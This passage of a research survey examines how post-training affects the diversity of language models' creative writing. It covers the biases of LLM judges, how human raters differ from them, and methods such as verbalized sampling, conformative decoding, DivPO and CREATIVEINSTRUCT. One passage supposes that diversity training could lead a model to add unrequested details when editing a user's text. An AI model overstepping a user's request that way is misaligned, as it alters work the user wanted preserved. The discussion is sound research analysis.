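*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) tested whether the training that makes a model's stories more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable stories when it acts as a judge. The researchers studied versions of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, which is built on the Mistral 7B base model. Each version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and the researchers measured the stories' surprisal using the other family's base model.

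Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow an instruction to compare two texts, so the researchers ended the prompt in the middle of a sentence naming the better story and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the results and fitted

p = a + b · (difference in surprisal) + c · (difference in log length),

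where p is the probability of choosing the first story. A negative b means that the judge leans toward the more predictable story.

| Version | OLMo 2 stories, surprisal | OLMo 2 as judge, b | Zephyr stories, surprisal | Zephyr as judge, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 nats | −0.057 | 2.105 nats | +0.024 |
| After instruction tuning | −9.2% | −0.048 | −24.9% | +0.023 |
| After DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | −24.0% | +0.076 |
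| After reinforcement learning | −7.7% | −0.069 | – | – |

The surprisal columns add a measurement missing from Sui's study of professional fiction, which did not use an outside model to score the base models' text. Tuned stories were more predictable even when a model from another family scored them, and nearly all of the change came with instruction tuning. The researchers removed only empty outputs, so some of the base stories' surprisal may still have come from incoherence.

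The judges changed much less. The stories in an average pair that OLMo 2 judged differed by 0.40 nats per token, so the base judge's slope of −0.057 shifts its choice toward the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points. The final version's slope shifts it by about 2.8 points. No tuned judge's preference for predictable stories rose by as much as one point. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out a rise of up to 2.7 points on an average pair or about 5 on the pairs that differed most.

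Another limit of the design is that each pair contained stories from two training stages, so a preference for less predictable stories looks almost the same as a preference for stories from earlier versions. To separate the two, the researchers tried to get Zephyr's final version to write stories that were less predictable but equally good. Asking for a story with a probability under 10% didn't raise surprisal. Raising the temperature to 1.3 raised it by 0.77 nats, but also produced a story in which a river appears on a map and then "hasn't existed for centuries". Picking out ordinary stories that happened to be less predictable gave a smaller difference, and two of the four that the researchers read scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence. Without knowing which story was which, the researchers preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. A judge that also prefers more predictable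 stories might simply be recognizing better ones.

Training had a larger effect on how the judges responded to story order and length. When they were asked which of two stories was more creative, reversing the order of the stories changed OLMo 2's probabilities by an average of 0.15 before tuning and 0.37 after. For Zephyr, the change rose from 0.15 to 0.21. After tuning, both families also favored longer stories more strongly on that question, but OLMo 2 favored shorter stories more strongly when asked which was better.

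Using the word "creative" in the question made the tuned models' judgments less reliable. In a separate check, the researchers paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which text was better, every version chose the intact story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, the base models chose it 95% and 88% of the time, but the tuned versions chose it only 13% to 48% of the time. Most of the tuned versions tended to pick whichever text came first, while Zephyr's instruction-tuned version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Researchers who ask a small tuned model to rate creativity should therefore run a check like this first.

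### What finished judges prefer

A judge can favor AI writing even if post-training did not create that preference. Tutone and colleagues had one large open model rate the same 200 stories that their human raters did, again without telling it who wrote them. The table shows how much higher the model-written stories scored than the human-written ones on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Human raters | Model judge | Judge's average for model stories |
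|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 | 5.00 |
| Originality | +0.05 | +0.32 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | +0.23 | +0.55 | 4.97 |
| Usefulness | +0.09 | +0.54 | 4.07 |

The judge significantly favored the model-written stories on all 11 qualities, while people did so on only two. The gap in the judge's creativity scores looks small because it gave almost every story the top score. A developer using this judge couldn't tell whether a new training method had made a model more original, because every model-written story already scored 5 for originality.

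The judge's ratings of the human stories also agreed poorly with people's ratings, with rank correlations of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It tended to give higher scores to stories it found easier to predict, even for originality and novelty. This doesn't contradict the small changes in OLMo 2 and Zephyr, because Tutone and colleagues tested a fully trained judge and can't say when it acquired its preferences. OLMo 2's base version already slightly favored predictable stories.

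Newer judges don't do much better on longer pieces. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, whose creative-writing part draws pairs of texts from WritingPreferenceBench. The texts average about 3,500 tokens. The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with the human annotators, and how often they switched to the other text when the order was reversed because they chose the same position again.

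| Judge | Agreement with annotators | Choice depended on order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (with reasoning) | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% |

The two columns show that the judges fail in different ways. Chen and colleagues averaged the results from both orders, so a judge that picks the first text in both orders gets half credit for that pair. If ties were rare, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the annotators on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, and a developer could use it by discarding the other pairs. Kimi-K2.6's choice rarely changed with the order, but only about 57% of its consistent choices were right, so checking both orders wouldn't help much. Written criteria made little difference for most judges. The benchmark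 did not include the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, which may judge better.

Errors like these make it hard to know how much tuning improves stories, but they are less likely to have created the apparent loss of variety. A judge that overrates AI-style prose scores tuned models too high on quality, which raises their effective diversity and hides some of the repetition. A judge could exaggerate the loss only if it also rated similarity, as GPT-4.1-mini did for Shypula and colleagues, and counted shared style as shared content.

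### Whose opinion counts?

In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's blind comparison, trained writers clearly preferred the human passages, while other readers were about evenly split. A researcher who replaces the judge with people could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model depending on whether they recruit from a writing program or a general website.

The choice of readers can also change a measurement of diversity. In the earlier example, each model wrote ten sea poems, of which four by the base model and five by the tuned model were usable. Suppose trained writers reject two of the tuned model's five as clichés and accept one more poem by the base model, which other readers had found baffling. The base model then has five usable poems and the tuned model has three, although the poems themselves are the same.

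The trained writers agreed with each other more, so their verdicts are more repeatable. Those verdicts still don't suit every purpose, because the writers may share a taste that people choosing a birthday poem don't. A magazine would learn more from the trained writers, but a company making a general assistant would need to know what its own users think. Readers' preferences are also a poor measure of originality, since West and Potts found almost no relationship between the two.

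### When a departure counts as an error

Readers and judges also need to know what the user asked for and how strictly to apply it. Suppose a user requests a sea poem that rhymes, has at most 12 lines, mentions a harbor, names nobody and ends with a question. Poem A meets all five requirements and scores 0.6 for creativity. Poem B meets all of them except rhyme and scores 0.7. CS4 multiplies coherence by the share of requirements met. If a benchmark does the same with creativity, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.56.

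A user who mentioned rhyme only because poems often have it might be delighted with B, but the combined score still penalizes B for not rhyming. The score can also be too lenient. If B scored 0.8 for creativity, its total would be 0.64 and it would beat A, even if the user was writing lyrics for a tune and couldn't use an unrhymed poem. Multiplying the scores fixes how much creativity makes up for a missed requirement, but the right amount depends on the user. An all-or-nothing check like the one in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning would give B zero. Reporting adherence and creativity separately would at least show how well each poem did on each.

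Other studies can't detect welcome departures. WritingPreferenceBench excludes answers that clearly violated the request, and Tutone and colleagues' raters never saw the prompts. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, judges were asked to choose the better of two stories, one that fit the prompt and one written for a different prompt. They chose the story that fit only 50% to 70% of the time. In all of these studies, the person who made the request was never asked whether a departure was an improvement.

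The choice of quality standard also affects effective diversity. If a text must meet every stated requirement to count, the most unusual texts will tend to be excluded, since breaking a requirement is one way to be unusual. But if quality is judged without regard to the request, a good poem about trains will count as a usable answer to a request for one about the sea.

### Which findings hold up?

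None of the four objections casts doubt on the repetition among current tuned models. The count of river metaphors included no base models, so incoherent base text couldn't have affected it. A model labeled the answers, but recognizing a river doesn't require literary taste, and expert and ordinary readers would give nearly the same count. If the count missed repeated structure, the true amount of repetition is higher. However, without a base model for comparison, the count can't show that post-training caused the repetition.

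Yun and colleagues' experiment with chat templates is better evidence of a cause. Training without the template made stories more varied without lowering the IFEval score, so the extra variety probably didn't come from a general failure to follow instructions. IFEval can't show whether the stories made sense, though. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found lower surprisal in stories from tuned models than in those from base models, a result that also doesn't depend on a judge or a reader's taste. The size of that difference is uncertain because of incoherent stories from the base models.

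Claims about how useful or good the texts are are less well supported. A base model's higher diversity score doesn't mean it offers a user more good stories, since the Tulu models offered more usable variety than their base models by GPT-4.1-mini's ratings. The preference for tuned Olmo 3 stories also comes from GPT-4.1-mini, and trained writers might prefer them by a much smaller margin.

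## Can a model follow instructions and still surprise the reader?

Current tuned models repeat themselves, and researchers have tried to reduce this by changing the request, the way a program picks each token, the preference tuning and the example texts. More variety is useful to a writer only if the model still follows the request. Some requests, such as correcting the commas in an essay, call for no variety, so it also matters whether the user can turn a remedy off.

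### Asking for answers with their probabilities

The simplest remedy changes only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers and a probability for each. For the sea poem, the prompt might read: "Write five short poems about the sea and give the probability of each. Sample at random from the full range of possible poems." In another version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 10%. The user can then read all five poems, or a program can pick one.

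Zhang and colleagues argue that this works because the most likely answer depends on the kind of request. A model asked for a joke about coffee will most likely give the most typical one, but if asked for five jokes with probabilities, it will most likely describe how common various jokes are, which it learned during base training. In their example using the 50 US states, models asked directly for a state kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote down probabilities, they were close to how often each state's name appears in a large training corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

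Nobody can count how often each idea for a sea poem occurs, so the probabilities may mean much less there. The model writes these probabilities as text instead of taking them from its own calculations. But the request may still help by making the model offer less typical answers alongside the typical ones.

In one example, a model had to continue the words "Without a goodbye". Three direct requests each produced a story in which a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

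Across poems, stories and jokes, diversity as measured by embeddings was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Request for five | Request for five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

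For jokes, asking for five was enough to get nearly all of the improvement. Asking for five gave about a third of the improvement for poems and almost none for stories, so the probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories. However, each row is based on only 90 pairs of texts.

A later test on factual questions with many correct answers was less favorable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when allowed 100 answers, reached 92.8% coverage with a plain request for all the answers and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. These results are limited evidence about stories, and both models are old. Zhang and colleagues also tested only models from 2025 or earlier. In their tests, larger models such as GPT-4.1 gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, which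 is a reason to expect the method to work on current models but doesn't establish that it does.

The standard prompt somewhat lowered the quality of the texts, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less so for larger models. Larger models avoided the loss when they reasoned first or gave their answers over several messages. Quality also fell when the researchers asked for too many answers at once. Asking for low-probability answers doesn't always produce unusual text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the same kind of request didn't make a 7-billion-parameter model's stories less predictable.

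Verbalized sampling gives variety only when someone asks for it, so a user who wants a paragraph proofread can leave it out. Users who have never heard of the technique don't benefit. A developer could add it to an assistant's standing instructions, but then it would also apply to proofreading unless the instructions made an exception.

### Mixing in the base model

Developers who run their own models can also change how the program picks tokens. Peeperkorn and colleagues propose conformative decoding, which combines a tuned model's probabilities with those of its base model. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of tokens that together hold at least 95% of the tuned model's probability. It gives each token t in that set the score

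γ log p_tuned(t) + (1 − γ) log p_base(t),

then converts the scores back into probabilities and draws a token.

Suppose that after "The sea was" the tuned model gives "calm" a probability of 80% and "grey" 16%, and only these two words pass the cutoff. Using the tuned model alone, the program would pick "grey" 17% of the time. If the base model gives the two words equal probability and γ is 0.5, the program picks "grey" 31% of the time. It never picks "literate", whatever probability the base model gives it. When the researchers mixed the models before applying the cutoff, variety rose more but the text was often poor.

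Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method with γ = 0.5 on the same 53 Reddit story prompts they had used to compare training stages. For four of the five tuned models, the stories written for a given prompt became significantly more varied in both wording and meaning. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose wording became less varied. It had lost the least diversity in tuning, so there may have been little to recover. The share of stories within the range of the human ones stayed the same or rose slightly, which suggests that quality did not drop, but no people read the stories. The researchers call the improvements modest.

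A writing application could set γ for each request, using 0.5 for a poem and 1 for an edit. A γ of 1 leaves the tuned model's probabilities unchanged. (The paper says that a higher γ increases diversity, but its formula implies the opposite.) The main drawback is having to run two models at once. The user also needs a base model, and companies don't release one for every tuned model.

### Training on unusual winners

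Ordinary preference tuning takes no account of whether a preferred answer resembles all the others. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, John Joon Young Chung and colleagues change this by giving more weight to unusual winners. Their version of DPO multiplies the loss for each pair by δ, the preferred answer's average distance from the other answers to the same request:

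loss = −δ · log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))),

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.

Suppose a request has three poems. Two are about gulls and are 0.2 apart, and the third, about tide tables, is 0.8 from each of them. The tide-table poem has a δ of 0.8, and each gull poem has a δ of 0.5. Only the winner's δ counts, so a pair that the tide-table poem wins counts 1.6 times as much as a pair that a gull poem wins, but the tide-table poem's higher δ has no effect on a pair it loses. The method needs at least three answers per request, because two answers would always have the same δ.

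Chung and colleagues trained models on Reddit stories and measured quality by readers' upvotes. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the texts became 23% more diverse while quality scores fell by 5%. For a prompt about a trembling new king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while the modified 8-billion-parameter Llama model also wrote about bear princes and a supernatural underwater world. The researchers report that the Llama model's stories were about as varied as a human-made dataset and similar in quality to GPT-4o's. But a quality score based on Reddit votes may favor a model trained on Reddit stories. Quality also fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but the researchers could fix this by adjusting the loss or using better stories.

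Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but change how the training pairs are chosen. They sample many answers to a request and score them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would pair the best answer with the worst. Their method, DivPO, forms a pool of answers near the top score and another near the bottom, then uses the most unusual answer in the top pool as the preferred one and the most common answer in the bottom pool as the rejected one. A setting, ρ, sets each pool's width as a share of the range of scores.

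Suppose five sea poems score 10, 9, 8, 4 and 2. With ρ = 0.3, the top pool contains the poems within 2.4 points of the best score, which are the first three. If the model is least likely to write the one of these that scored 8, that poem wins. Training then favors good texts that the model seldom produces, which should counteract any typicality bias in the reward scores.

The paper's headline result is a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO, but the models in that test wrote only lists of five keywords for a story, and the lists scored 6.4% lower on quality. When an unmodified Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, the method still gave more variety than DPO at similar quality. The results on general requests are stronger. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on 10,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, then tested them on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows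 how many different words appeared across 32 answers to a request, and how often a model judge preferred the answers to GPT-4 Turbo's after adjusting for length.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Different words | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 1,327 | 41.7% | 1,985 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
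| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

With ρ = 0.3, the answers were only 4% longer than DPO's but used a third more distinct words, so length explains little of the gain. The differences in win rate between DPO and the versions with ρ = 0.3 and 0.4 are too small to mean much. At ρ = 0.5, where the pools include every answer, the win rate fell by ten points and the answers doubled in length. *Diverse, not Short* controls for length when choosing pairs. It reports more varied text from only 3,000 pairs, with small losses or gains in quality.

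These methods still score each answer separately and then adjust for how unusual it is. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, instead use determinantal point processes, which score a whole set of answers by how different they are from each other. In the simplest case, two answers with similarity s get 1 − s², so two identical poems score zero. The result of any method depends on what its measure of difference can detect, and *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and openings became less varied even with diversity-preserving training.

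Training of this kind changes the model for every request, so the user can't turn it off. DivPO could also teach a model to overstep. Suppose a model produces 32 edits of the paragraph about the grandmother's bees, and 31 only join sentences while one adds the smell of clover. If the reward model scores the clover version nearly as high as the best, DivPO trains the model to prefer it because it is the rarest. Lanchantin and colleagues noticed a related problem in the keyword test. Their reward model didn't penalize answers that broke the five-word limit, so they set those scores to zero by hand for the evaluation. No simple program could detect an unwanted detail in someone's memoir in order to penalize it.

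### A model that switches modes

*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) tries to confine variety to parts of a text. It starts with BACo, a method that switches between a base model and a tuned model while writing. BACo takes punctuation and predictable tokens from the tuned model and less predictable tokens from the base model. The researchers used BACo to write 12,000 answers to 4,000 writing requests, put one special marker before each stretch of base-model text and another after it, and then trained the tuned model on these answers. The finished model writes the markers itself and shifts to a freer style between them, so it no longer needs the base model.

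To measure plot variety, GPT-5 mini treats each story as a graph of characters, places and events, and estimates how many changes would turn one graph into another. Reversing the order of events should raise this estimate a lot, but renaming a character such as Elara should not affect it. GPT-5 mini also rated relevance from 1 to 5, and a reward model based on human preferences rated writing quality from 1 to 10. The table compares the original tuned models with the retrained ones.

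| Model | Plot variety | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 → 0.545 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 → 0.523 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 → 0.483 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 → 0.498 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 → 0.478 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Coherence and relevance fell for all five models, although Sahu and colleagues say that the method doesn't sacrifice quality. Relevance is the closest of these scores to constraint adherence. Writing quality did rise for four of the five models. The markers seem to increase plot variety, because every model showed less of it when trained on the same texts without them.

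The retrained Llama model also repeated names less. In stories written for the same prompt, 37% of its names for people and places were unique, compared with 18% for the original model. When asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the original opened three stories with the same phrase about waking to an "eerie silence", while the retrained model opened each one differently.

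Three students with technical backgrounds compared sets of five short stories from the two Llama models. They judged the retrained model's set more creative 70.3% of the time and more diverse 57.4% of the time, though with 50 prompts the diversity result could easily be chance. They agreed so little about quality that Sahu and colleagues left those ratings out, so there is no human evidence that retraining preserved quality.

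The user can't directly control when the model writes a marker. A developer could probably block the opening marker during edits, but the researchers tested the method on stories and mathematics problems, not on edits. They don't report how often the model would switch modes while correcting grammar.

### Broader and better examples

Another approach is to change the texts models learn from. In *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that existing datasets consist mostly of stories, so models learn little about how to write a rap verse or a podcast script. For each of 13 genres, they listed 5 to 15 conventions, such as rhyme scheme for rap. GPT-5 mini then wrote new requests by combining themes from Reddit story prompts with a random selection of a genre's conventions, and a larger model answered them.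 This produced about 50,000 examples.

Some of the requests specify no conventions and others specify all of them, so a model trained on them practices both open-ended and detailed requests, which most other remedies don't attempt. All three models tested scored higher on WritingBench after training, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 43.7 to 60.6. Two other judges confirmed the improvement for Llama and Qwen3. A score for how many distinct answers a model gives rose from 3.87 to 4.81 as the researchers added genres. They don't say whether they kept the number of examples constant, so some of that increase could come from more training data. In a human evaluation on 50 prompts, the new data scored only slightly higher than two existing writing datasets (59.3, against 57.7 and 56.9).

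One of the paper's examples shows that a model can follow a genre's conventions without being original. When asked for metal lyrics about a corrupted wizard, the trained model added a title, timestamps and named spells, which suit the request better than the original model's generic verses. But it also added a character called Elara, the name of the woman who vanished in all three of Zhang and colleagues' directly prompted stories.

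In *COIG-Writer*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model the decisions behind a text as well as the text itself. They collected 1,665 Chinese texts in 51 genres. For each, annotators reconstructed a request that could have led to it and wrote out the reasoning a writer might have followed. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this material, mixed with different amounts of general data in Chinese and English. People compared its writing with that of a model trained only on 20,000 general examples. The table shows how often they preferred the model trained on the creative data.

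| General examples added | Chinese requests | English requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 42.2% |
| 20,000 | 62.8% | 46.5% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because both models trained on the same general examples. The creative data clearly helped in Chinese but not in English, where 46.5% is close enough to half that the two models may be equally good. The abstract gives the gap between the languages as 89.26 points, but the last row shows 16.29. Without general data, the model answered 12% of the English requests in Chinese. The researchers conclude that creative skill doesn't transfer between languages, but acknowledge that there may have been too few examples suited to English.

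*COIG-Writer* also includes a case where the literal answer was wrong. A request called for a retelling of the classic tale of Wu Song fighting a tiger, with critical commentary. The model trained only on creative data just retold the tale, and the one trained only on general data went off topic. The model trained on both included the commentary. That model used a narrower vocabulary in Chinese than the general model did, even though people preferred its writing. The study didn't measure how much answers to the same request varied, so it is evidence of better writing but not of more varied output.

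### Training on one author's books

A writer may care less about variety in general than about text that sounds like their own. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's blind comparison offers some evidence on this, because it also included a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on an author's complete works. When models had only a prompt to work from, trained writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. With the fine-tuned model, they preferred the model's passage in about 62% of comparisons and tended to find it closer to the author's style. The other readers had been nearly evenly split when models were only prompted, but they also favored the fine-tuned model.

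This is probably the clearest case of one remedy improving both instruction following and quality, since the instruction was to imitate the author. But the passages were short, and the brief supplied their content. Imitating a known style also isn't the same as being original, since a model trained on one novelist's work could still give that novelist the same plot every time. If many writers each had their own model, their texts might differ more from one another, but the study didn't test that.

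The variety here comes from choosing a different model, so a novelist could use the fine-tuned one for fiction and an ordinary one for a lobby notice. The fine-tuned model might also suit some edits, because its rewrites would be more likely to sound like the author. However, a model trained to produce an author's prose might also rewrite sentences the author wanted left alone. A beginner with a few finished stories doesn't have enough text to train a model this way.

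### When variety is unwelcome

Some newer methods aim to give developers more control. *PRISM* (2026) argues that existing methods rarely let anyone make a model's output more diverse on demand, and proposes an adjustable way of sampling from a model's different kinds of answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) ties each kind of answer to an explicit token, so in principle a program could request a particular kind or leave the choice open. A writing assistant would still have to work out whether the user wants variety, which a request like "Make this better" doesn't reveal.

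None of these studies reports a separate test on editing. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on real users' requests, some of which were probably edits, but they give one score for all tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked that verbalized sampling didn't harm factual accuracy or safety, but that doesn't show whether a model leaves a user's wording alone.

Such a test would have to count changes the user didn't ask for, with and without the remedy, instead of scoring diversity. If a model is asked 50 times to improve the flow of the paragraph about bees and returns nearly the same careful edit each time, a diversity score would count this as collapse, although the user has lost nothing. If the remedy led to 30 different edits, 12 of them with invented details, the diversity score would rise even though the assistant had become worse.

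The nearest evidence comes from *COIG-Writer*, where people saw no difference in quality between the models' instruction manuals and proposals. This suggests that creative training need not make conventional documents worse, but the models were writing new texts and did not have to preserve a user's wording.
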